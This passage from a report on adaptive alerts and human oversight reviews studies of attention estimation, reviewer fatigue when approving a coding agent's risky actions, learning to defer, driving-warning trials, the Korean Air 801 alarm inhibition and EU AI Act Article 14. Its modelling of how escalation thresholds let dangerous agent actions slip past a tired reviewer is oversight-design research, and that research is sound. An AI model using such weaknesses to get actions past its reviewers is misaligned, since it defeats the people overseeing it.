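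Horvitz and colleagues tested only one part of the system on real data, the classifier that scores messages by urgency. They trained it on about 1,500 messages. One of the three researchers then rated the urgency of 200 messages, and the classifier's scores correlated closely with those ratings (0.9). Many people at Microsoft received an early version of the software, but the paper doesn't report testing whether it judged their activity correctly or helped them work better. The evidence is therefore about the importance of messages and doesn't test premise 5, which is about the state of the person.

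It is also hard to estimate how disruptive an interruption will be. *Intelligent Notification Systems*, a 2017 survey, describes research by Rosenthal and colleagues which found that this varies between people. One phone user may not mind interruptions at work, while another finds them very disruptive. A system with the right probabilities would still interrupt at the wrong times if it used another person's tolerance for interruptions.

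### Learning when to highlight

Klößner and colleagues estimate which of the 32 drone readings the supervisor has up to date in her mind. Their software uses *reinforcement learning* to learn when to highlight a reading. It tries highlights in a simulation and gradually favours those that lead to smaller penalties.

The simulation keeps three lists: the true readings, what the supervisor believes each reading to be, and which readings the screen is highlighting. At each step, the drones' readings change and the software chooses which to highlight. A gaze model then assigns each reading a probability that the supervisor will look at it next, and the simulation draws one reading at random according to those probabilities. Her belief about that reading becomes correct, while her other 31 beliefs stay unchanged and may go out of date.

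The reward at each step is

−Σ *w* × |true reading − believed reading| − 500 × number of highlights,

where *w* is the weight of each kind of reading. A rotor counts as 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, with a weight of 100. A wrong belief about a rotor therefore costs 100 per step, while a highlight costs 500. If later penalties counted as much as immediate ones, a highlight shown for one step would pay for itself only if it shortened the mistake by more than five steps. In fact the software discounts later penalties by 5 per cent per step, which raises the requirement to six.

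Drone 3 met a dangerous wind just as a rotor recovered, and the software highlighted the rotor. The simulated supervisor looked at the wind and then at the rotor, after which the software removed the highlight. It left the still-dangerous wind unmarked because she had already seen it.

This outcome depended partly on luck, because the simulator happened to generate a glance at the wind. The software had highlighted the reassuring information and left the supervisor to find the danger. The reward allows this because it penalises wrong beliefs regardless of the harm they might cause. It penalises believing that a working rotor has failed as heavily as believing that a failed rotor works, although only the second mistake is likely to cause a crash.

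The simulation also skips the hardest part of premise 5, because the software has direct access to the supervisor's beliefs. With a real person, it would have to infer them, probably from an eye tracker. And the simulated supervisor takes in every reading it looks at.

The gaze model draws on data from 28 people, whom Wu and Feit (2025) recorded for *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*. Each participant watched four simulated drones for four rounds of five minutes. A yellow highlight marked about half of the critical situations. Participants detected 96 per cent of the highlighted situations, in 1.3 seconds on average, and 75 per cent of the others, in 5.2 seconds. They also searched the rest of the screen less when there was a highlight, which supports a penalty for highlights but doesn't show that 500 is the right amount. A critical situation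 arose in about four of every five 15-second intervals, far more often than on a real shift.

The model may be least accurate at predicting how attention responds to a highlight, which is what the software needs to learn. In the same drone task, people's attention reached a highlight after about a second and had partly moved on after four. Wu and Feit (2024) found in *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* that TASED-Net, a model that predicts where people look in a video, did not capture this rise and fall. Klößner and colleagues used a version of TASED-Net that they had tuned to the drone screen, which may have reduced the problem. They give examples of successful highlights and acknowledge that the software sometimes failed to highlight a reading when it should have, but they do not report how often it did better than a simple rule.

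### A reviewer who tires

Other researchers ignore where people look and count how much they have done. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled someone who reviews a coding agent's actions. A language model and some fixed rules give each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the others wait for the reviewer. After ℓ reviews, her chance of catching a dangerous action is

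*r*(ℓ) = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − *C*),

except that it never rises above 1 or falls below 0.2. *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half of them by the 50th review, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous, through the model and looked for the share to escalate that would let the fewest dangerous ones through.

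| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, about 35 dangerous actions get through at the best escalation rate, compared with about 47 when she sees every action. Reviewing harmless actions uses up some of the period in which she is reliable.

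A short calculation shows when a request is worth making. Suppose she is past her capacity but has not yet reached the minimum, and *D* dangerous actions are still to come before she does. One more review lowers her chance of catching each of them by 0.02, so it costs 0.02 × *D* catches on average. If the action in question is dangerous with probability *p*, reviewing it gains *p* × *r* catches. The software should therefore ask only if

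*p* > 0.02 × *D* / *r*.

With *r* at 0.8 and ten dangerous actions to come, the threshold is 25 per cent. Near the end of the session, with *r* down to 0.4 and one dangerous action to come, the threshold is 5 per cent. The software should then ask a tired reviewer about more actions than before, because she has little reason to save her attention for later.

This odd result depends on what happens to actions that don't go to the reviewer. In Turan's model, they go ahead, so even a poor review is better than none. If the software instead blocked risky actions whenever the reviewer was tired, fewer dangerous actions would get through, but the agent would finish less of its work.

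Each threshold in Turan's table stays the same throughout the session, so the table does not test an adaptive alert. The result supports choosing a static threshold that accounts for fatigue. The best share to escalate is the same for capacities of 10 and 25, which suggests that a designer does not need to know a reviewer's capacity precisely.

The reviewer was simulated, and Turan alone labelled the actions as safe or dangerous. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles. It classed 45 of the 125 actions as safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Agreement across the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If real reviewers differ as much, the share of dangerous actions that get through will depend partly on whose labels the researcher uses.

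### Learning to defer

Turan's software can only let an action through or ask about it. In *learning to defer*, software learns from past cases how to answer and when to pass a case to a person. The basic rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the software to be right. Most earlier versions assumed that the person's accuracy stays the same all day.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption. Their system, FALCON, decides whether to defer each case from the case itself and the number of cases, *n*, that the person has already handled. Her accuracy first rises as she warms up:

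*S* + (*P* − *S*) × (*n*/*m*)² for the first *m* cases,

and then falls:

*B* + (*P* − *B*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *h*))).

*S*, *P* and *B* are her starting, peak and lowest accuracy, *h* is the point halfway down the decline, and *k* sets how steep it is. With one set of values from the paper and a session of 200 cases, her accuracy rises from 90 to 100 per cent over the first ten cases. It is still 98 per cent after 50 cases, then falls to 85 per cent after 75 and 72 per cent after 100, and levels off at 70 per cent.

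In FALCON, the designer also sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the person, for example 55 and 65 per cent. If the software breaks a limit during training, the penalty grows until it complies. The upper limit caps the person's workload, and the lower one prevents the software from excluding her.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four collections of images, including everyday objects and colon tissue. Their measure was accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between person and machine. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.9 to 3 percentage points. For everyday objects, they also tried three kinds of simulated person:

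| Simulated person | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Barely tires | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires at a normal rate | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires quickly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The gain is small when the person barely tires, as expected, but the reason for the larger gains is not obvious. In the simulation, the person's accuracy depends only on how many cases she has had. If she gets 60 cases out of 100, she will answer the same number correctly on average whichever 60 they are. The best policy is then to give her the 60 that the machine is most likely to get wrong, regardless of her fatigue. Fatigue does affect how many cases she should get, but the constraint largely sets that number in advance. So when FALCON and the earlier methods send her the same share of cases, FALCON's advantage presumably comes mainly from better choosing which cases the machine keeps. The earlier methods may have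 learned to make that choice less well because the simulated person's accuracy kept changing.

Fatigue would affect the choice of cases if some were harder or more tiring for the person than others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a task's difficulty affects how tiring it is, but leave this to future work. Their simulated person also never recovers during a session, so the software cannot learn to give her a break.

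### Does the result follow from the assumed fatigue curve?

An obvious objection to both models is that their conclusion, that some requests are not worth making, follows from the assumption that every request tires the reviewer. Turan accepts this, calling the result a direct consequence of the assumed fatigue. With no fatigue, the 0.02 in the calculation above becomes zero, and the software should ask about everything.

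People's accuracy can change during a day's work. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning but 72 per cent in the late morning. Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with a decline taken from an older mammogram study, in which the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings. FALCON still did better than the other methods, but the person in the test was simulated and the images showed colon tissue.

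Neither study shows that the number of cases caused the decline in accuracy, which may instead come from the time of day or the length of the watch. In both models, only the cases sent to the person tire her, so sending fewer keeps her fresh. If time is the cause, sending fewer cases would not prevent the decline. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's swapped-command test. In Yan's experiment, fewer approval requests did not lead to more careful checking.

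Mou and colleagues offer a partial answer because their method does not need this assumption. Their software learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session and handles more cases itself when that accuracy is low. They took the patterns of change from three people who had each labelled 200 small photographs for an earlier project. When they replayed these people's real answers, the combined accuracy of software and person was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time. The third gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

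This is the only one of these tests to use people's real answers, but Mou and colleagues trained the software on an accuracy curve derived from the same 200 answers they replayed. The test therefore doesn't show that software could predict the same person's next session.

In a simulated version of the test, software that used only the photograph and its position in the session did about as well as software that also tracked whether the person's recent answers were correct. A timetable may therefore be enough if a person's bad periods recur at the same times. Tracking recent answers helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it added at most about 0.6 points.

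Mou and colleagues also tested their method with simulated people who improved with practice instead of tiring. It still gained about 0.9 points in classifying abusive Twitter posts, so the benefit of following changes in accuracy does not depend on fatigue. In a separate test with chest X-rays, they exaggerated a published pattern of radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain is weak evidence about real hospitals.

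The objection therefore holds against the claim that fewer requests will keep a reviewer alert. To test that claim, someone would need to vary the number of requests while keeping the hours the same. The objection is weaker against the claim that software can work around a predictable bad hour. But the software still needs some of the reviewer's answers. If it stops sending her requests when she is tired, it cannot detect when she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check.

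### Estimating workload from a submarine's instruments

Conklin and colleagues do without a fatigue curve. They propose to estimate the workload of a submarine's crew from what the ship's systems already record about its surroundings and activity. These are some of their rules:

| What the ship's systems record | Estimated workload |
|---|---|
| Torpedo in the water, someone overboard or a weapon powered up | High |
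| At periscope depth or travelling on the surface | High |
| Surfaced for communications, or in dock | Medium |
| Deep | Low |
| Tracking more than 15 other vessels or objects | High |
| Three or more manoeuvres in the past hour | High |
| Training displays in use | Low |

The system separately estimates *exposure*, the likelihood of a real cyberattack through an outside connection. High workload raises the threshold for showing low-value alerts, and high exposure lowers it. During a routine communications session, the crew has time and the submarine is exposed, so the sailor who monitors the network should see more alerts. When the submarine has no outside connection and is evading a torpedo, minor alerts can wait. A system that combined the two estimates into a single score could easily silence alerts on a busy, connected submarine, where an attack is more likely and harder to notice.

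The software also estimates the risk of each event and chooses how much of the AI's reasoning to show. It can record the event without showing it, show the sailor only the riskiest step, ask for a review of the whole explanation, or, if the submarine can communicate, refer the event to a team on shore. As the crew gets busier, the software shows the sailor fewer and shorter items.

Conklin and colleagues include two safeguards. The software keeps a record of everything it handles alone, so someone can check it later. It also sends the sailor occasional items for review regardless of workload, so the sailor stays in the habit of checking.

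The rules still need calibration. For example, workload counts as low when all tracked vessels are more than about three nautical miles away, but as high when there are more than 15 of them, so 20 distant vessels fit both rules. Conklin and colleagues say resolving the overlap requires recorded data. They also exclude some signals that an attacker could manipulate, such as how fast the display changes.

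The estimate covers the whole control room, so it is the same for a rested sailor and an exhausted one. It also doesn't account for how long a watch has lasted. On a deep, quiet passage it would show plenty of spare capacity, although the vigilance decrement is most likely during a long, uneventful watch. The design would give the sailor more to review at such times, which might help break the monotony.

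Conklin and colleagues have not simulated the design or tested it on people. They call its central claim, that a ship's surroundings predict how well its crew reviews alerts, a hypothesis. A drone company could test a similar claim by checking its records to see whether supervisors miss more real alerts when the wind is strong or many drones are in the air. If such conditions add no predictive value beyond the AI's own confidence, Conklin and colleagues accept that their design would offer no advantage over ordinary sorting by risk.

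## Whether adaptive alerts help, and the objections to them

Premise 6 is that adapting the alerts prevents more harm than it causes, which only trials with people can show. A full test would compare an adaptive alert with a static one, use a sensor to estimate each person's state, and measure how people responded to danger. A 2007 US driving study did all three and found no significant benefit. Other trials have found benefits, but mostly in easier conditions, where the software did not have to detect what the person was attending to.

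### Car warnings that follow the driver's attention

The driving study was part of SAVE-IT, a five-year US programme on adapting car warnings to distraction. According to Smith, Witt and Bakowski (2008), in *A Final Report of SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 15)*, the government contributed about $3 million. Ford and Delphi, the car-parts company that led the work, added about $2.6 million.

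*On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype* (LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues, 2008) describes a car with a camera on the steering column that tracked which way the driver's head was turned. The car warned that it was drifting out of its lane only if the driver had faced away from the road for the previous two seconds. It warned of a collision with the car ahead later than usual if the driver had just been looking at the road, and earlier if the driver had looked away for more than a second.

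A driving simulator experiment supports the idea behind these rules. In *A Final Report of SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology*, Smith, Bakowski and Witt (2008) had the car ahead brake suddenly while some drivers were doing a task that took their eyes off the road. Drivers received a red flash with a tone, the flash alone, or no warning.

| Warning | Distracted drivers who crashed | Attentive drivers who crashed |
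|---|---|---|
| Flash and tone | 3 of 17 | 3 of 20 |
| Flash only | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| None | 15 of 20 | 3 of 19 |

Warnings had a large effect on distracted drivers and no detectable effect on attentive ones, as premise 1 predicts. The experiment had about 20 drivers per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit for attentive drivers.

Earlier warnings also helped distracted drivers. Those warned half a second after the car ahead began to brake were braking at 2.26 seconds, compared with 3.11 seconds for those warned a second later. Two of the ten drivers with the later warning crashed and none with the earlier one did, but this difference could be chance. But drivers reacted no faster when the warning also appeared on the screen they were looking at. Adapting the warnings to mental distraction, when the driver is watching the road but thinking about something else, also showed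 no benefit.

In these experiments, the researchers knew who was distracted because they had set the distracting task. Brown, Marshall and colleagues instead used a camera to detect distraction in *A Final Report of SAfety Vehicle(s) using adaptive Interface Technology (SAVE-IT) Program* (2007). They put 64 people through three ten-minute drives in a large simulator. One drive ended with a gust of wind that pushed the car out of its lane, and another with the car ahead braking hard. Adaptive warnings brought no significant safety benefit over fixed ones.

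The result doesn't show that adaptive warnings are useless, because drivers' reactions varied widely and the collision test had only eight people in each combination of conditions. The head tracker also handled quick glances between the screen and the road badly, so the adaptive and fixed warnings may have come at nearly the same moments. But people with several things to watch often glance like this, so the failure is relevant to a drone supervisor. Smith and colleagues' summary of the programme leaves this trial out of its section on collision reduction.

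LeBlanc and colleagues tried the system in a real car. On a test track, 26 drivers each had two drives in which a dummy car ahead braked while they were entering a destination. In 27 of the 52 drives, the driver had not noticed the braking before the warning came, and in those cases drivers with adaptive warnings braked about 0.9 seconds sooner than those with fixed ones. But only seven drivers were unaware in both conditions, and among them the difference could have been chance. LeBlanc and colleagues call the evidence weak, though the programme summary reports the result without that caveat.

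Twelve of the drivers then drove almost 2,000 miles on public roads in Michigan. Adaptation cut lane warnings from 9 to 1 per 100 miles and collision warnings from 6 to 2.4. In a separate trial in Indiana, 22 of 28 Delphi employees preferred the adaptive version, mostly because it sounded less often. The Michigan drivers had no clear preference, and six of the 11 who were asked wanted both versions in their car.

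Fewer warnings are an improvement only if the missing ones were useless. Researchers reviewed 53 collision warnings that the adaptive system had suppressed in Michigan and judged none of them useful. This is encouraging, but if one in 20 suppressed warnings had been useful, there would still have been a 7 per cent chance of finding none among 53. The road trials were also too short to measure crashes, because at the US rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, 2,000 miles would produce 0.004 crashes on average.

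### Telling supervisors only what they don't know

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reports a clearer result. It analysed data from 114 people, recruited online, who watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems, which participants had to click on. Beforehand, they read a briefing that covered either most of the coming problems or only a few.

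A voice assistant helped the participants. For one group, it named all problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. For the other group, it adjusted its alerts to what the participant had read. Someone who already expected drone 3's battery to fail might hear only "battery low", while someone who didn't would also hear the drone's number. The shorter alerts took 1.7 seconds on average and the full ones 2.8, so the adaptive assistant had time to mention more of the unexpected problems.

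| | Static alerts: problems detected | Adaptive alerts: problems detected |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing covered few problems | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Briefing covered most problems | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| All scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |

The gain for well-briefed participants was small enough that it could be due to chance. People understood the short alerts well. Their first click after an alert was correct 93 per cent of the time, and they did not find the task more mentally demanding. But they were no better at reporting afterwards which readings had been critical, so the alerts may help a supervisor act without helping her explain the situation to the next shift.

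About half of the extra detections came from problems that arose late in a scene. The static assistant had used up its speaking time by then, so it mentioned none of these problems, and participants caught 47 per cent of them. The adaptive assistant mentioned 83 per cent of the late problems, and participants caught nearly 90 per cent. A better static assistant might have closed some of this gap by using short phrases for everyone. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their two assistants differed in what they mentioned, when they mentioned it and in how much detail, so it is unclear from the trial which difference mattered.

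The trial supports premise 6 but does not test premise 5, because the researchers wrote the briefings and could tell the software what each participant knew. On a real shift, the software would have to infer this from what the supervisor had looked at, heard or done. The command-centre trial by Jei and colleagues, which did use an eye tracker, had a less clear result.

### Alerts that follow the task

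Some adaptive alerts work without estimating a person's attention. Airliner warning systems, for example, are designed on the assumption that pilots are busy during take-off. The Airbus A320 holds back most minor warnings from about 80 knots until it has climbed to 1,500 feet, and it displays a message while it does so. An engine fire still sets off a warning. Decades of routine use show that pilots can work with such a rule, but they don't show how many accidents it has prevented.

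Other common ways to reduce alarms are static, such as silencing the low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off or setting a longer alarm delay for one patient. Trials of these changes can show the value of a better fixed rule, but they can't test premise 6.

### Indirect evidence from adaptive automation

Trials of adaptive automation are more common than trials of adaptive alerts, but they provide only indirect evidence about alerts. Adaptive automation reduces a supervisor's work by taking over part of it, whereas changing an alert only affects what she knows about her work.

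Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether briefly taking over an automated task reduces complacency. Participants flew a simulator for three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, some of them took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. Until then, every group had caught few of the automation's failures. Afterwards, those who had taken over caught significantly more than those who had not. The benefit appeared both when everyone in a group took over at a fixed time and when only those who had been monitoring badly did, so a fixed schedule was enough to produce it.

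Wilson and Russell (2007) used software that slowed down simulated drones when the operator's brain, heart and eye activity indicated a high workload. Operators did better with this help than without it. The result suggests that software can detect when intervening would help, at least in a laboratory where people wear sensors and the software is trained on their individual patterns. Slowing the drones also gave operators more time, which an alert cannot do.

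Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation. On average, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, improved safety measures such as noticing failures by 0.30, and reduced reported workload by 0.50. An effect of 0.30 means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 62 per cent of the comparison group. These averages may overstate the benefit of adaptation, because some comparison groups had no automation and some of the "adaptive" systems let users do the switching.

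Several of the studies found no improvement in performance, especially when workload was low. The effects also depended on what triggered the change. Automation that took over when people performed badly sometimes made their workload feel heavier and left them more tired and anxious, perhaps because they worried about losing control whenever they made a mistake. An earlier review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins's *Adaptive Automation* (2020), also found that adaptive automation generally improved performance, but it found only limited research on whether adaptive automation helps operators recognise and recover from the automation's failures.

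### When the estimate is wrong

The most direct objection to adaptive alerts is that software will sometimes misjudge the supervisor and withhold an alert she needs. LeBlanc and colleagues thought some wrongly delayed collision warnings in SAVE-IT were probably inevitable with the technology of the time. The lane rule had a more obvious gap, since a driver falling asleep while facing the road would count as attentive and get no warning. They suggested adding a separate drowsiness detector.

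The camera also measured only whether the head was turned left or right, so a driver looking down at a phone in her lap could pass as attentive. An eye tracker would detect that she was looking down.

One reply is to use the estimate only to add alerts or give them earlier, and keep the ordinary alert as a minimum. If the software wrongly decides a driver is attentive, she still gets the warning a fixed system would have given. In the Michigan trial, earlier timing added only five collision warnings. In Delphi's simulator, earlier warnings made distracted drivers brake sooner. The main benefit of suppressing alerts was less annoyance. For cars, this cautious version may keep most of the safety benefit.

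Earlier alerts work less well for a drone supervisor who is overloaded, because she needs fewer interruptions. The software could delay minor alerts for a limited time and send serious ones to a colleague. If it can no longer track her eyes, it should return to the fixed rule and notify her.

### When silence changes its meaning

Even when the software estimates workload correctly, the supervisor may not know what the absence of an alert means. In the rotor example, the best gauge threshold in calm weather was 127.5 for an attentive supervisor and 133.8 for an overloaded one. A rotor that has set off no alert has about a 1 in 9,400 chance of failing at the lower threshold and about a 1 in 3,700 chance at the higher one. The risk without an alert is therefore about two and a half times as high when the software estimates that she is overloaded, and she can't allow for that unless she knows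 the estimate.

People do not easily work out how adaptive alerts behave. Brown and colleagues told their drivers that the warnings would adapt to their behaviour, but most noticed no difference between the adaptive and fixed versions, and those who did often explained it wrongly. Nearly three-quarters did not think the system monitored the driver. The drivers had only half an hour to learn the system, and professional supervisors would get more training. Still, drivers who misunderstand a system after being told how it works are unlikely to know when the absence of a warning is less reassuring.

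*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) recommends that automation show pilots what it is doing and why. An alert system could do this with a line on the screen such as "4 minor alerts held" and a way to open the list. Reading the line takes some attention, but much less than four interruptions would. The line has to stay simple because a supervisor dealing with a drone fire has no time to read about thresholds.

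Predictable rules reduce the need for explanation. For *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight plant operators and concluded that screens in safety-critical work should adapt only in limited and predictable ways. Six designers tried the resulting principles and found them especially workable for alarm handling. A few interviews can identify what operators would accept, but they can't establish whether operators would miss fewer failures with such screens.

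Letting the supervisor switch modes herself avoids surprises, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. Vogl and colleagues warn that it gives an overtaxed pilot another task, but Johnson cites experiments in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the automation themselves. As a reasonable compromise, the software could suggest holding back minor alerts and let the supervisor accept by pressing one key, though she might not have enough attention left even for that.

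### Whether quiet makes people complacent

If an adaptive system suppresses most alerts, the supervisor may stop looking for trouble. The drivers in Brown and colleagues' study said that having the system would make them feel more confident about drifting out of their lane, following another car too closely and driving while tired. They were reacting to the whole set of warnings, fixed as well as adaptive, and the study did not measure whether they would take those risks. But drivers who take more risks because they trust the warnings would be in more danger when the software wrongly suppresses one.

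Reducing the number of alerts can also make a broken system harder to notice. A driver who normally gets nine lane warnings every 100 miles may notice when they stop. If the driver normally gets only one, several hours without a warning are normal, and a disconnected camera could go unnoticed for weeks unless the car checks it and reports the fault.

However, false alarms are a poor way to keep people alert because they also teach people to ignore real ones. The experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy points to a better remedy. A drone supervisor could take over one routine check for a few minutes at a quiet time, or answer an occasional question about where a drone is heading. Both keep her involved without falsely warning her of a problem.

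### Watching the person who watches

Monitoring a supervisor's eyes, heart or brain is an intrusion even when it works. In the SAVE-IT simulator, some drivers received a report on where they had been looking during the previous drive. One compared it to driving near a police car, while another felt safer being monitored. A supervisor at work has more reason to object, because an employer could use records from such monitoring to discipline or dismiss her.

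Her objection also points to a practical problem with the alerts. If she believes her manager will see how often she looks away, she may learn to keep her eyes on the screen even when she isn't paying attention. The software will then record her as highly attentive when she is tired or distracted, and withhold alerts she needs.

The company could process the camera image on her own workstation, use it only to time alerts and delete it within seconds. She would have to trust the company to do this, so someone outside management should be able to check. The company may also be able to do without the camera and time alerts using the number of unanswered requests, the phase of the task and the time since her last break, which reveal less about her. In the simulation by Mou and colleagues, a timetable did about as well as tracking a person's recent answers.

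Closer monitoring is easier to justify in some jobs. Uber's test drivers, for example, could kill someone by looking at a phone for a few seconds. But workers may accept a camera that times alerts without accepting one that reports misconduct, or the reverse.

### Korean Air 801

The most serious objection is that suppressing alerts can hide the one that matters. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill more than three nautical miles short of the runway at Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

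The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service. The captain was tired and confused about whether it was working, and he descended too early. The cockpit's ground-proximity warning system worked, and the first officer called for him to abandon the landing, but the captain did not respond properly. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach. It found that the FAA had also contributed to the accident by deliberately inhibiting a warning system on the ground.

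That system, called the minimum safe altitude warning, alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is flying dangerously low. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the FAA installed it at Guam in 1990 to cover a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles. In 1993, FAA technicians prepared new software to stop frequent nuisance alerts. The software silenced the system everywhere within 54 miles of the radar, leaving only a ring one mile wide, which was less than 4 per cent of the original area and far from the airport.

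According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), FAA staff had meant the change to be temporary but left no record of the agreement. The change took effect in February 1995. An FAA evaluation that July listed it for information only, which required nobody to act, because the agency had no policy on such inhibitions. A 1996 software update kept the restriction. The next evaluation, four months before the crash, did not mention it.

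The NTSB concluded, in findings reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), that a working system would have given the approach controller audible and visual warnings about 64 seconds before impact. That was enough time for him to call the airport tower, for the tower to warn the crew and for the crew to climb. A second system, for long-range radar, was still working but gave only a visual warning, six seconds before impact.

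One objection is that the controller at Guam might not have responded to a warning. The controllers studied by Allendoerfer and colleagues ignored most low-altitude warnings, but they usually had nothing left to do. The Guam controller depended on the warning because he had passed the flight to the tower and stopped following it on radar, although he was still responsible for monitoring it.

The recorded times also show how an adaptive rule might have behaved. The warning would have come at about 1:41:22 a.m., midway through a 16-second call between the controller and colleagues in Oakland. Software that held back all alerts during calls would have delayed it by eight seconds, which might not have mattered, but waiting for a longer quiet period could have used up much of the remaining minute.

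Sending the alert to the tower controller instead might have worked better, because that controller had only this aircraft to look after and could speak directly to its crew. An alert in the tower would have saved a phone call, but the tower's radar display was not yet certified.

The inhibition at Guam was a fixed rule that did not depend on workload, so the accident is not a direct test of adaptive alerts. Anyone who opened the settings at Guam could in principle have seen the ring, but adaptive software could make a similar mistake harder to find because the suppressed area would change from minute to minute.

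### Comparing the safeguards

Guam gives a concrete way to compare four safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it could have done at Guam | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never suppress the most serious alerts | Warned the controller 64 seconds before impact | Brings back nuisance alerts about serious dangers |
| Audit what the system suppresses | Revealed that it covered almost none of the area | Useless if nobody has to act on the result |
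| Review a sample of suppressed alerts | Shown whether any of them had been real | Too late for the aircraft concerned |
| Use simple rules that expire | Ended the temporary inhibition automatically | May bring back the original problem |

Of these measures, only a list of alerts that the system may never suppress directly protects a particular flight. The burden it adds depends on how accurate those alerts are. After the crash, the FAA adjusted the settings at Guam and restored the system within 17 days, but controllers still got about 18 nuisance alerts a day. At ten seconds each, checking them would take three minutes a day. That seems a small burden, although so many false alerts could also weaken trust in the real ones. If a drone company put every rotor and battery alert on such a list, it would soon recreate the overload that adaptive alerts are meant to prevent. The list should contain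 only alerts about imminent and severe harm, and engineers should try to make those alerts more accurate before considering silencing them.

Reviewing a sample of hidden alerts is better for finding a bad rule than for preventing harm from a particular missed alert. Suppose the software hides 1,000 alerts a week, two of which are important. A reviewer who checks a random 50 each week has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one important alert in any given week, and about a 64 per cent chance over ten weeks. The reviewer would probably find the problem sooner by first checking the alerts with the most serious possible consequences. Some of the sample should still be random, in case the software has classified serious alerts as minor.

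An audit needs an owner with the power to change the rule. The FAA's 1995 evaluation identified the inhibition but led to no change. With an expiry date, someone would have had to justify renewing the inhibition or let it lapse. The Airbus take-off rule expires once the aircraft has climbed high enough, and the pilots can see that it is active.

Checking the settings may not be enough. After the crash, the FAA recertified the warning system at all 193 sites that had it and flew test aircraft at 23 of them. The flights revealed a previously unknown area at Florence, South Carolina, where warnings were inhibited. The FAA then made flight checks part of commissioning a new radar. A drone company could run a similar test by simulating a rotor failure while the software classifies the supervisor as overloaded, and checking that the alert reaches someone who can act on it in time.

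## What laws and standards require of human oversight

Rules on human oversight can require a person to supervise the system, a working alert, or evidence that the person responds in time. Few go as far as the FAA did after the Guam crash, when it began flying test aircraft past its radars to check whether a warning would reach a controller. The EU's AI Act, the broadest law on the subject, requires a person and the tools to intervene, but covers evidence of timely responses in much less detail.

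### Who the AI Act covers

The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. A system is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment.

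Delivery drones and robotaxis mostly fall outside these duties, because aircraft and cars have their own EU safety laws. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files. An AI agent that reads job applications and proposes which ones to reject is a clearer case of a high-risk system. Having a recruiter confirm each rejection does not exempt the employer from the Act. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reports the Commission's view that a high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person takes part in the decision.

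### Article 14: what the provider must build

Article 14 applies to the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use (paragraph 1). The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (paragraph 2). Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and the provider can either build them into the system or specify them for the customer to carry out (paragraph 3).

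The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table's last column gives an example of how a recruiter's oversight could still fail.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | How oversight could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She has 400 applications to clear by the evening |
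| 4(b) | Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on AI | She knows this and over-relies anyway |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The explanation is clear, but she has stopped reading it |
| 4(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | She could, but she almost never does |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She notices the fault after the rejections have gone out |

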